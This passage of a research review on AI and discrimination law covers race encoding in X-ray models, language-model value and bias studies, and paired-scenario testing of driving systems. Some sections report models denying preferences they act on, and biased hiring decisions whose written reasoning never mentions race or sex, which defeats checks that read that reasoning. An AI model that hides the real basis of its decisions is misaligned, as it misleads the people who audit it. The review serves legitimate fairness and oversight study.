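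Removing race barely changed the average difference in AUC between the best-served and worst-served of four racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. Some of that difference is probably chance, since the best and worst of four groups will differ in any finite sample. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, allowed for chance in tests of 117 chest X-ray models at the Boston and Stanford hospitals. No model had a significant racial difference in AUC within either hospital. Differences arose when the models used the same threshold, the score above which a model reports a finding, for everyone. False alarm rates then differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital, with a median difference of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, with a median of 6. The pattern was the same in another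 299 models, some of them built on a network with random weights.

A hospital could even out these rates by setting a separate threshold for each racial group, but that would make race an input, which a ban on direct discrimination would probably forbid. Lotter instead set a separate threshold for each X-ray view, which reduced the racial gap in missed illness without requiring anyone to record the patient's race at diagnosis.

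### Attempts to remove a trait

Researchers have tried for years to produce internal states from which nobody can read a trait. Adversarial training does this with two networks. The main network produces the internal state and a diagnosis, and the adversary tries to predict the trait from that state. Training adjusts the main network to minimise

diagnostic error − λ × adversary's error,

so the main network scores better when the adversary fails. The number λ sets how much that counts. In experiments on text, Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that the adversary could end up guessing at chance while a fresh classifier, trained afterwards on the same internal states, still recovered the writer's traits. The main network had learned to defeat one adversary, and the information remained in a form that another classifier could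 find. Incomplete removal can still help. Among the methods that Yang and colleagues compared, an adversarial one had the smallest average fairness gaps at other hospitals.

Linear concept erasure replaces this contest with a formula. *LEACE* (2023) makes the smallest possible change to the internal state X, in average squared distance, such that the edited state X′ and the trait Z satisfy

Cov(X′, Z) = 0.

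For a trait with two values, zero covariance means that every number in the edited state has the same average in both groups. No linear predictor of the trait can then have a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function. In the two-number network above, the method would remove the difference between the numbers and keep their sum, so the diagnosis would not change.

The guarantee covers averages, and groups with equal averages can still differ. Suppose one of the numbers is always 0 for women and is either −1 or 1, equally often, for men. Both averages are 0 and the covariance is 0, but squaring the number separates the sexes perfectly. Similar information remains in real networks. After Kim and colleagues removed the linear information, a small neural network still identified sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91.

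He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found the same in photographs of faces, where LEACE left linear classifiers close to chance and nonlinear ones at 0.86 or better. They also tested a removal method that subtracts the average difference between groups from each person's data, much as Kim and colleagues did. In the chest X-ray data, this made the trait easier for a nonlinear classifier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. Some of the 0.91 for race may therefore come from the removal itself.

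He and colleagues prove their main result for any trait associated with the disease. Suppose 30% of old patients and 10% of young patients have some illness, and a model gives every ill patient a score of 1 and every healthy patient 0. The average score is 0.3 for the old and 0.1 for the young, so the scores are correlated with age because the illness is. Erasure requires equal averages. A linear score can meet that requirement and still detect the illness only if it treats old and young patients with the same diagnosis differently, for instance by subtracting 0.2 from every old patient's score. A developer who fully complied in this way with a ban on encoding age would have built a score that depends on age.

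Erasing a trait can make a diagnostic model much worse when the trait is strongly associated with the diagnosis. He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, with collapsed lung as the diagnosis and the presence of a chest tube as the trait to be hidden. A chest tube is not a protected trait, but it is a demanding test because 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Erasing the tube lowered the AUC of a linear diagnostic model from 0.907 to 0.731, but lowered that of a nonlinear model by only 0.021. After the erasure, an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870.

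The researchers then removed only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis. Linear diagnosis recovered to 0.865, and the tube was no easier to detect than before. The small loss in Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that race is much less strongly associated with most findings, so erasing it linearly should usually reduce diagnostic performance far less.

Other researchers edit the image before the network receives it. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained a disease network on X-rays from Boston, and probed it for information about race using X-rays from Stanford.

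| Images | Probe for race (AUC) | Diagnosis (AUC) | Average racial gap in diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Everything outside the lungs masked | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Masking hid race best, but it made diagnosis worse and did not narrow the gap. Cropping offered a better trade-off, although it did not hide race from the probe on Boston images. All the race scores are far below the 0.97 that Gichoya and colleagues reported, because this network was trained to detect disease rather than race and the researchers had already limited the data to one frontal image per patient.

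### What a ban can demand

A rule that no diagnostic model may encode race would outlaw practically every X-ray model, including one with random weights. The US rule on decision support tools raises a similar problem, because it requires hospitals to look for tools with input variables that measure race. If an X-ray counts as such a variable, a hospital has to list every tool that reads X-rays. Otherwise, the hospital can leave them all off the list, however well they encode race.

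A rule against using race could distinguish one model from another, but enforcing it requires intervening on the model. An examiner would change the information about race inside the finished model, leave its last layer unchanged, and count how many diagnoses change. Researchers make similar interventions on language models. The examiner should also make random changes of the same size for comparison, since any disturbance will alter some borderline diagnoses. If the examiner changes only the linear part of the information, a model that uses race in a nonlinear way could still pass.

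In *AI alignment in medical imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026) instead train a generator to redraw a patient's X-ray as if the patient were of another race, while keeping the anatomy and signs of disease unchanged. They then test whether the diagnostic model's predictions shift. On Stanford and Boston data, the test flagged about 96% of strongly biased models, but also about 15% of the least biased ones. If a regulator examined 100 models, ten of them strongly biased and the rest as good as the least biased group, the test would flag about ten biased models and about 14 others. A flag could therefore justify a closer look but not a penalty.

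The method also assumes that the generator can separate race from everything else in the picture. The experiments on filtered and cropped images give reason to doubt this, because no one has found a part of an X-ray that carries information about race and nothing else. If bedside X-rays are more common in one racial group, the examiner also has to decide whether the redrawn patient should have a bedside X-ray. The House of Lords had to make the same choice about Mr James's pension status, and the outcome of his case depended on it.

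## Language models asked to choose between lives

A prompt may state a protected trait ("a 70-year-old woman"), or the language model may infer it from how someone writes or where they studied. Language models are easier to test than models that read X-rays, because researchers can edit a sentence far more easily than an image. Some researchers ask a model directly whose lives it would rather save. Others change the description of a patient, a defendant or a job applicant and compare the model's decisions.

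### From forced choices to an exchange rate

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The main experiments used 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. The researchers asked about each pair ten times in each order, because models often favour one letter.

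They then fitted a *utility* to every outcome, a number that rises the more often a model chooses that outcome over others. Each utility varies at random around an average μ with a spread σ, so that

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the bell-curve function that turns a distance into a probability. Two outcomes with the same average give 50%. To check the fit, the researchers predicted choices that they had held back. In the conference version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities predicted 92.0% of these choices for OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. GPT-4o's answers were therefore far from arbitrary.

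To compare groups, the researchers varied the number of lives in each group and fitted a curve:

utility of N lives from group X = a_X × ln(N) + b_X.

The exchange rate is the number of lives from one group that has the same utility as one life from another. GPT-4o's answers implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life and about ten Christian lives were worth one atheist life. They also ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and Chinese lives above American lives. Mazeika and colleagues add that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

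A rate of ten to one sounds like an almost absolute preference, but it need not be. It compares the effect of the group with the effect of the number of lives, so a model that hardly responds to numbers can have an extreme rate. In these two invented cases, the slope a is the same for both groups and the variances add up to 1:

| | Model responds strongly to numbers (a = 1) | Model responds weakly to numbers (a = 0.1) |
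|---|---|---|
| Chooses the favoured group, one life against one | 99% | 59% |
| Chooses 1,000 lives over one life in the same group | almost always | 76% |
| Exchange rate | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

For a rule like Germany's, the first row matters most. An exchange rate alone does not reveal it.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting on subjects that included lives saved, grouped by religion and by country. In all 28 combinations of model and subject, the utilities predicted at least 85% of the held-back choices, so orderly answers are easy to reproduce. Models may not act on those answers, however, and the paper's subtitle refers to "a utility-behavior gap". Mazeika and colleagues had found some connection between utilities and responses to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility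 option more than 60% of the time, but this still tested only how they answered questions.

### Neutral answers, order and setting

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives from different countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, the model consistently valued all lives equally. When the researchers removed the midpoint, the model could no longer rate two lives as equal, and its answers produced a ranking of countries. People had behaved similarly in Bigman and Gray's follow-up to the Moral Machine.

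Neutral answers are common on other subjects too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their preferences, and the share of such answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested seven models on trade-offs specific to AI systems and found meaningfully coherent preferences in 4 of 48 combinations of model and category (8.3%).

These results are a strong reason not to treat GPT-4o's ranking as a settled set of values, but they are a weaker defence of a system that has to choose. If a hospital has one bed and its software must name one patient, a model that stays neutral when given that option could still name the same kind of patient every time. A developer can avoid this by letting the software report a tie and settling it with a coin toss.

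The order of the options raises a similar problem. In close comparisons, GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B", whatever the letters stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference between the options. They point out that the utilities fit much better after averaging over both orders, which turns "always A" into 50%. But averaging would cancel a meaningless habit just as well. A deployed system usually compares each pair once, in one order, so the position of a name on a list could determine who gets treated.

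The way researchers count refusals also affects the result. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* counts an unusable answer as half a vote for each option, while other studies discard it. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 comparisons and picks the same group in eight of the other ten. Discarding the refusals gives that group 80% of the votes, and splitting them gives it 53%.

The question is also ambiguous. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts do not fix a baseline, so each model may use its own. For instance, if a model's baseline is that cancer has already been cured, it may assign little value to news of a cure. Likewise, a model may rate "ten people in country X are saved" as a piece of news, rather than as an outcome in which the people in the other option die. A question that tests how models allocate harm should state what happens to both groups under each option.

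*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the utilities stay the same when the task changes. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, made the same choices with no stated task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason before answering. The 50 outcomes included one averted death and one added year of life in each of seven world regions, and each model made 122,500 choices.

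The overall order of the 50 outcomes barely changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. The order within the human-life outcomes was less stable in some models, with an average correlation of 0.80 for the smaller Llama model and for Qwen, compared with 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model that always ranked an averted death above an added year, and otherwise ordered the regions at random, would average about 0.75. A correlation of 0.80 is therefore weak evidence that a model ranks regions consistently, while 0.98 is fairly strong evidence.

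The size of the preferences varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio between their utilities across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. These ratios differ from the lives-for-lives rates of Mazeika and colleagues, and they can become very large when one utility is close to zero, though the median is less sensitive to this. One result is hard to dismiss as an artefact of ratios because it concerns only rank. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

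Mazeika and colleagues had also checked for stability by translating the questions, rephrasing them, changing the labels and inserting unrelated software logs. The utilities stayed nearly the same. But none of those tests gave the model a different task in which to use its answer, as a hospital or a carmaker would.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar forced-choice method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. It ranks people, companies and countries by how much a model trusts them or would like to see them gain influence. These rankings cannot be used to update the ten-to-one figure, because a model could distrust a country's government and still value its citizens' lives as much as anyone else's. That figure and the tests by Trhlik and colleagues concern nationality, region and religion, whereas the vehicle and triage rules are mostly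 about age, sex and disability.

### The same patient with a different label

Clinical studies come closer to testing harm allocation, because the model has to choose what to do with a patient. Omar and colleagues (2025) wrote 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency department cases, changing the patient's social and demographic labels but not the clinical facts. They collected more than 1.7 million answers from nine models.

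The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the results. All nine models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as for other patients. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported these differences.

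More urgent care can do harm even when it looks like a benefit. An unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks, and in a crowded department every patient who moves up the queue moves someone else down. Estimating how many patients the difference in mental health assessments would affect also requires a base rate, because six times as often could mean 6% instead of 1%, or 60% instead of 10%.

Later studies have extended the design. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, varied patients' demographic characteristics in simulated clinic cases. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that the bias depended on both the model and the task. One, Qwen, recommended transfer more often for uninsured patients. It also gave lower estimates of women's need for pain medication,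 which is a possible denial of care by sex.

*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) examined emergency triage for combined effects of sex and race. The language models handled missing data and patients unlike those in the training records better than conventional machine learning did. Both are advantages in an emergency department, so a hospital might have good medical reasons to adopt a model that fails a test for bias.

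### A dialect in place of a named race

Labels make an experiment easier to control, but a system can also infer a person's traits from text that never states them. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers of two dialects without being told who the speakers are.

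The researchers gave language models tweets in African American English or standard American English and asked about the person who wrote them, without mentioning race in the prompts. In one setting, they used 2,019 pairs of texts with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". In the other, they used unrelated tweets in each dialect, since people who speak differently often write about different things.

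In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence about them, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the defendant used African American English and 62.1% when the defendant used standard English. For defendants already guilty of first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In further tests with Appalachian English and deliberately noisy text, neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against irregular spelling adequately explained the associations.

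The average percentages mostly describe older models that nobody would now consider for such a task. Ten of the twelve model versions came from the GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 families, which developers had not trained on human feedback, and the newest was a 2023 version of GPT-4. But the pattern also held for GPT-4 alone, and the experiment showed how training can keep a test from detecting a bias.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which had received it. They scored the adjectives that each model most strongly associated with African Americans, or with speakers of the dialect, from −2 for very negative to 2 for very positive:

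| Average score of the adjectives | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| When the prompt named African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| When the prompt only contained the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the change in the first row was statistically significant. During feedback training, raters mark down insulting answers about a named group, so the model learns to respond differently when the group is named. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the common feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Training therefore left the response to dialect almost unchanged.

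This is why a model can pass a test that names a trait and fail one that hints at it. An examiner who types "Black" or "aged 80" into a prompt is probably testing cases the developers have already trained for. To check whether a triage model uses age, the examiner should also try a retirement date, an old-fashioned first name or a mention of grandchildren. But a hint rarely suggests only one trait. A mention of grandchildren, for example, could also suggest that the patient has someone to care for them at home.

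More recent models do react to hints, but they do not always disadvantage the same group. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, removed names from CVs and added membership of an alumni network, either of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or of a mostly white one in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. The experiment used a different hint and decision, so it does not show whether the same models would still convict speakers of African American English more often.

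### Missing from the written reasons

A regulator might hope to check compliance by reading the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. Karvonen and Marks tested how much such a check would catch. They gave models real CVs from information technology, changed only the applicant's name to signal race and sex, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias.

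In a bare prompt, these instructions reduced the bias to close to zero. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture. With details from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose Black applicants for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white applicants with the same CV. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female applicants, a preference that a ban on choosing by race or sex also covers.

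The researchers then searched the written reasoning for mentions of race or sex, using keywords and a second language model, and found none. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, in a setting where it chose to interview Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 CVs, its decision changed when the name changed, but none of its explanations mentioned race or sex.

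In those 63 cases, the model justified both accepting and rejecting the same qualifications. Each explanation could look sensible by itself, because most CVs have both strengths and weaknesses. A reviewer would notice the problem only by comparing the two decisions.

A model's written reasoning is weak evidence of compliance because it may omit factors that affected the answer. Karvonen and Marks suggest that it may be more reliable in difficult tasks, which a model cannot complete without working through the steps. Screening a CV is easy enough for a model to decide first and produce a plausible justification afterwards. Written reasoning might be more reliable in a complicated triage case, but the experiment did not include one.

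An examiner has good reason to suspect a breach if a model writes that it chose a patient because she was younger, but learns very little if the model doesn't mention age. If regulators penalised only explanations that mention age, developers would have a reason to train models to leave it out, even if age still affected the choice.

### Editing a trait inside the model

Instructions failed once the prompts became realistic, so Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal states. They used the method on four open models, since it requires access to the inside of the model. For each trait and each layer of the network, they

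- fed the model texts about people from two groups, for example with typically Black and typically white names, and averaged its internal states for each group;
- took the difference between the two averages, adjusted its scale and treated it as the direction of the trait;
- found the midpoint between the groups along that direction;
- moved every internal state to that midpoint whenever the model read an application.

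In symbols, if v is an internal state, u the direction with length 1 and b the midpoint, the edited state is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

If one group averages 6 along the direction and the other 2, the edit sets every applicant's value to 4. It leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. This edit gives every individual the same value along one direction, whereas linear erasure in the X-ray studies gave groups the same average.

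The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all. In settings without bias, it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. On a general knowledge test, two models lost less than half a point, but the smallest, Gemma-3 12B, lost 3.7.

The direction came from short artificial texts, but the edit also reduced the bias from college names in real CVs. Changing the information about race changed the decisions, which is better evidence that the models use this information than a probe could give. Karvonen and Marks admit that a college may also signal prestige or region, but an edit built from names should not remove much information about either.

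Mazeika and colleagues instead retrained a model's preferences. They had a language model play groups of six citizens, with profiles drawn from US census data, and trained a small Llama model to match the groups' votes. Its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on new questions. The method trains a model to follow the votes, whatever they are, so it carries the same risk as training a car on raters' choices.

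### From hiring to triage and driving

An examiner can apply the hiring experiment's design directly to triage by keeping a patient's clinical facts fixed, changing a name or a hint, embedding the case in a realistic hospital prompt and counting how many decisions change. The finding about written reasons should also serve as a warning for triage, because one task is enough to show that a biased decision can come with an explanation that shows no sign of bias.

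Scarcity deserves particular attention because the gap in hiring returned when places became scarce. If scores follow a bell curve and a model adds a tenth of a standard deviation to one group's scores, 54% of that group qualifies when half of the other group does, a relative advantage of 8%. When only 10% of the other group qualifies, 11.9% of the favoured group does, an advantage of 19%. A test in a hospital with plenty of beds could therefore understate the advantage the same model would give that group in a pandemic.

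The size and direction of the bias do not transfer. The edit also cannot be assumed to work for age or disability, because Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and white applicants, and men and women. Disability covers many conditions that may not share a direction inside a model. Age is a scale, and moving everyone to a midpoint would in effect make the model treat every patient as middle-aged, which a hospital could not accept when dosing a five-year-old.

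Even among adults, editing out age could lead to more deaths, unlike editing out race from hiring. In the earlier intensive care example, ignoring age meant fewer survivors when nobody had measured lung reserve. An edit would have to remove any preference for younger patients as such while keeping the information age gives about survival, but a single direction in the model may well encode both.

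The driving experiments by Yoldas and colleagues would be a practical place to try it. Qwen-3's advice in them varied widely with the pedestrian's traits, the scenes already exist in matched versions, and researchers can edit the model because its weights are public.

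## Testing a driving system with paired scenarios

Yoldas and colleagues tested language models that read text, so they could change a pedestrian's traits by changing a phrase. A car reacts to moving images, so an examiner has to change how a person looks while keeping the rest of the street the same, which a simulator makes possible. The German authority could already require such simulations, but the ordinance does not describe one.

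### A test an approval authority could run

Suppose a car is driving down a narrow street at 50 km/h when two people step out from behind parked vans 10 metres ahead, one on the left and one on the right. Even braking hard, at 8 m/s², the car needs about 12 metres to stop, and it has room to miss one person but not both. In one run, both people look about twenty. In the other, the person on the left looks about eighty. Everything else stays the same, including the people's positions and speeds, the light, the contrast between their clothes and the background, and how much of each body the vans hide. The examiner records which path the car takes and whom it hits.

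If the car hits a different person in the second run, and nothing in the simulation is random, the change in appearance caused the change in path. A general tendency to swerve right would affect both runs equally, so it could not explain the difference.

Simulators and driving software often contain randomness, so the examiner should use the same random seed for both runs in a pair and also include pairs in which nothing changes. If the car hits a different person in 2% of identical pairs, a 2% rate in pairs that differ by age is not evidence that the system responds to age. Pairs that differ only in the colour of a jacket are a stricter control, because they show how easily any visible change alters the decision.

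The choice of scenes matters as much as the number. If a lorry blocks the path on the right, the car will go left whoever is standing there, so a manufacturer could pass with thousands of such pairs. A small preference changes the car's choice only when the two paths are almost equally good. The examiner can find such scenes by moving the person on the right sideways in small steps until the car's choice flips, then repeating this with an older-looking person on the left. If the choice then flips 20 cm later, apparent age affects it as much as 20 cm of clearance does.

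### What the counts can prove

Suppose that the car's choice changes in none of n independent pairs. If the true rate of change were r, this would happen with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Independent pairs, none changed | Upper limit on the rate of change |
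|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Germany requires tests of at least three parameter combinations for a dangerous scenario. If a tester ran only three pairs and the driving system made the same decision in both versions of each, the result would not rule out that age decides most dilemmas.

The limit holds only if the pairs are independent. If an examiner makes 300 pairs from ten streets by shifting the pedestrians a few centimetres, and the car behaves the same way throughout each street, the test contains only ten independent results and the upper limit is 26%, not 1%. The limit also covers only the kinds of scene the examiner sampled at random. Searching for close calls is the best way to find a preference, but those scenes belong in a separate count because they overstate how often the preference would matter.

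When some choices change, the examiner can test whether the changes favour one group. Suppose the car's choice changes in 100 of 1,000 pairs. In 60 of them the car hits the person on the left only when that person looks old, and in the other 40 only when that person looks young. If neither age were favoured, each of the 100 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the split were 120 out of 200, the same proportion, the probability would fall to about 0.006.

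An authority should not treat the 0.057 result as grounds to clear the car. If the car hardly ever changes its choice when both scenes in a pair are identical, the 100 differing pairs already show that apparent age altered its choice in a tenth of the scenes. The German and EU bans cover weighting by personal characteristics in either direction, so a car that hit the older person by day and the younger person at night would break the rule in every dilemma, even though its totals could balance.

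Testing many traits creates false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the 0.05 threshold, a car with no preferences has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The examiner can deal with this by retesting each flagged trait on new scenes.

### Published tests up to 2026

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. The tester only needs to know how the answers for two related scenes should compare, not the right answer for either one. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied it to unavoidable collisions in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. Their test appears to be the closest published one to the test described here. Their fairness rule requires the car to drive identically in two scenes that differ only in protected attributes, and their list of these includes gender, age, skin tone and height.

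Tang and colleagues tried the method on a commercial simulator, VIRES VTD, and its built-in driving system. They put a woman on a zebra crossing in front of the car and a girl in the lane to the left, and started the car too fast to stop, for example at 100 km/h. The car was more likely to hit the girl than the woman. In another scene, the car hit a pedestrian instead of a boar.

The paper does not give the number of runs for either result. In the scene with the girl, the car may always swerve left around whoever stands in front of it, which would also explain why it hit her. Swapping the woman and the girl would show whether this is the reason. The rule of identical driving is also too strict for a camera-based model, which may brake a few milliseconds later after any visible change, so an authority would need to set a tolerance.

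Other researchers have built tests of the same form for ordinary driving. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes the rules that a car should slow down when a pedestrian appears at the roadside, and that its steering while avoiding an obstacle should stay the same if the tester adds more road users. *AutoMT* (2025) derives such rules automatically from traffic law, and three experts rated how well the rules matched the law.

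Researchers have also edited real camera images. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) used a vision-language model to propose edits to 1,000 road scenes. The model proposed a usable edit for 615 of them, such as turning a green light red (193 scenes) or adding a pedestrian (145). The study compared the planned path before and after each edit. In the successful examples it presents, adding a pedestrian, a stop sign or a red light shortened the path or made the car brake. *SparseWAM* (2026) used 400 pairs for each of four edits: removing the vehicle ahead, inserting a pedestrian, and changing the scene to night or to rain. Adding a pedestrian can show whether a system responds to a person's presence, but not whether its response depends on who that person is.

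The parts of such a test therefore exist, but the full test is still a proposal. Nobody appears to have published a test that puts a driving system into unavoidable collisions, swaps one person's age or sex in hundreds of independent pairs, and reports how often the path changed. The German and EU rules also don't set an acceptable rate of change.

### Why road crashes cannot replace simulation

A real crash happens once, so nobody can find out what the car would have done if the person on the left had been younger. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) uses the driving simulator CARLA for this reason, since it can replay the same world and change only what the car did or whether an event occurred.

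Dilemmas are also too rare. Suppose a car has to choose between an old and a young person once in every 100 million kilometres. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100,000 km a year would face one such choice a year. Collecting 100 would take a century, during which the manufacturer would have replaced the software many times. Even with 100 choices, a 60 to 40 split would not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

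However, simulated dilemmas can be too simple. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeats an argument by the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids that real driving involves uncertain outcomes and decisions that unfold over time, unlike a trolley problem with two fixed results. The test should therefore include scenes in which a pedestrian may jump back or the car may narrowly get past. The examiner can run each version many times and compare how often each person is hit and which path the car usually takes.

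Simulated people also look different from real ones, which can hide discrimination or make it appear where there is none. If the simulator's old people are young bodies with grey hair, a car that recognises age by gait will pass the test and then discriminate on the road. If the simulator draws children badly, the car may react to a strange shape that no real child has. A result of 3,000 unchanged pairs therefore limits the rate of change to 0.1% only in the simulator, and the rate on the road remains unknown.

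Better simulated people would narrow the gap. *DiverSim*, a pedestrian image generator, lets users control age, gender, ethnicity and mobility aids. Adapting the car's model to the simulator is more problematic. *RESFL* (2025) retrained a model on 6,000 CARLA images to reduce the mismatch, which is reasonable in research, but an authority that did the same would be approving a different model from the one on sale.

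The authority could instead check the simulator against a result already measured on real streets. Li and colleagues found that detectors miss children much more often than adults. If a car's detector misses children more often than adults in real photographs but not in the simulator, the simulated children are too easy to see, and the authority should not trust the age results. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that skin tone and body size affected detection in simulation, and recommends testing on both real datasets and simulated scenes.

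Edited photographs keep the real street, but the editing software can change more than the examiner asked for. *SparseWAM* warns that an edit may fail silently, for example by altering other road users or the road layout, and its human reviewers rejected 1.82% of the edits. Replacing a person is harder than adding rain. *GeoBiaset* (2026), which tests whether models guess a photograph's location differently depending on who is in it, made 28 versions of each background, covering seven races and four combinations of gender and attire. The prompt was written to keep the lighting and background the same, but the paper notes that the background's appearance and the person's position may vary. In a driving test, the whole difference in results could come from the person being 30 cm closer to the kerb in one version.

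For this reason, Yoldas and colleagues did not edit photographs. Instead, they compared different photographs in which the model itself judged that the pedestrian wanted to cross and the car needed to stop. They acknowledge that this is less robust than using a true pair.

### What counts as using the trait

The examiner changed the apparent age but kept both people's walking speeds fixed. This follows one definition of using a trait, and other definitions give different results.

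Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Let A be the trait, X the person's other recorded features, U the background factors that the trait does not cause, and Ŷ the decision. The definition requires, for every decision y and every alternative value a′ of the trait,

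P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a).

To apply it, the examiner estimates U from what is known about the person, changes the trait, and works out how the person's other features would have changed as a result. Suppose people typically walk at 1.4 m/s at twenty and 0.9 m/s at eighty. An eighty-year-old who walks at 1.0 m/s is 0.1 m/s faster than usual for her age, so at twenty she would have walked at 1.5 m/s. A car that steers towards the faster walker could treat her differently at that speed, so it fails, although it passes when her age is changed and her walking speed is kept the same. The car that compares each person's speed with the usual speed for their age passes, because she is 0.1 m/s faster than usual at either age.

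Counterfactual fairness therefore requires more than the German and EU bans, which forbid weighting on the basis of a characteristic. A test that changes the characteristic but keeps the pedestrian's walking speed fixed fits their wording better, at least if legislators accept walking speed as a legitimate reason to choose a path.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, make that acceptance explicit. They draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and trace the routes from a trait to a decision. A *resolving variable* is a feature that the trait influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. On their sceptical view, every route is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable. On their benevolent view, a route is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. The sceptical view would accept the faster-walker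 car if walking speed is a resolving variable and reject it if not. They also prove that statistics on traits, features and outcomes are not generally enough to determine whether a decision is discriminatory in this sense, even when everyone agrees on the resolving variables.

Their test for a proxy P is to set it by intervention, written do(P = p), and see whether the distribution of decisions R changes. There is no proxy discrimination if, for all values p and p′,

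P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)).

Deleting the proxy from the inputs may not achieve this. Suppose a planner scores each pedestrian's chance of getting clear as 10 times their walking speed in m/s, and a walking frame slows a person by 0.3 m/s. Even if the planner gets no information about frames, giving someone a frame lowers their score by 3 points. To cancel the drop, the planner has to detect the frame and add 3 points. The score will still depend on age to the extent that age itself slows people down, which the benevolent view allows.

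*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* instead looks inside the program for *proxy use*, which it defines as an intermediate calculation that is strongly associated with the trait and also influences the output. The association must hold in both directions. A whole camera image is not a proxy for age, even though it reveals a person's age, because knowing the age is not enough to reconstruct the image. An internal number that rises and falls with age could be a proxy.

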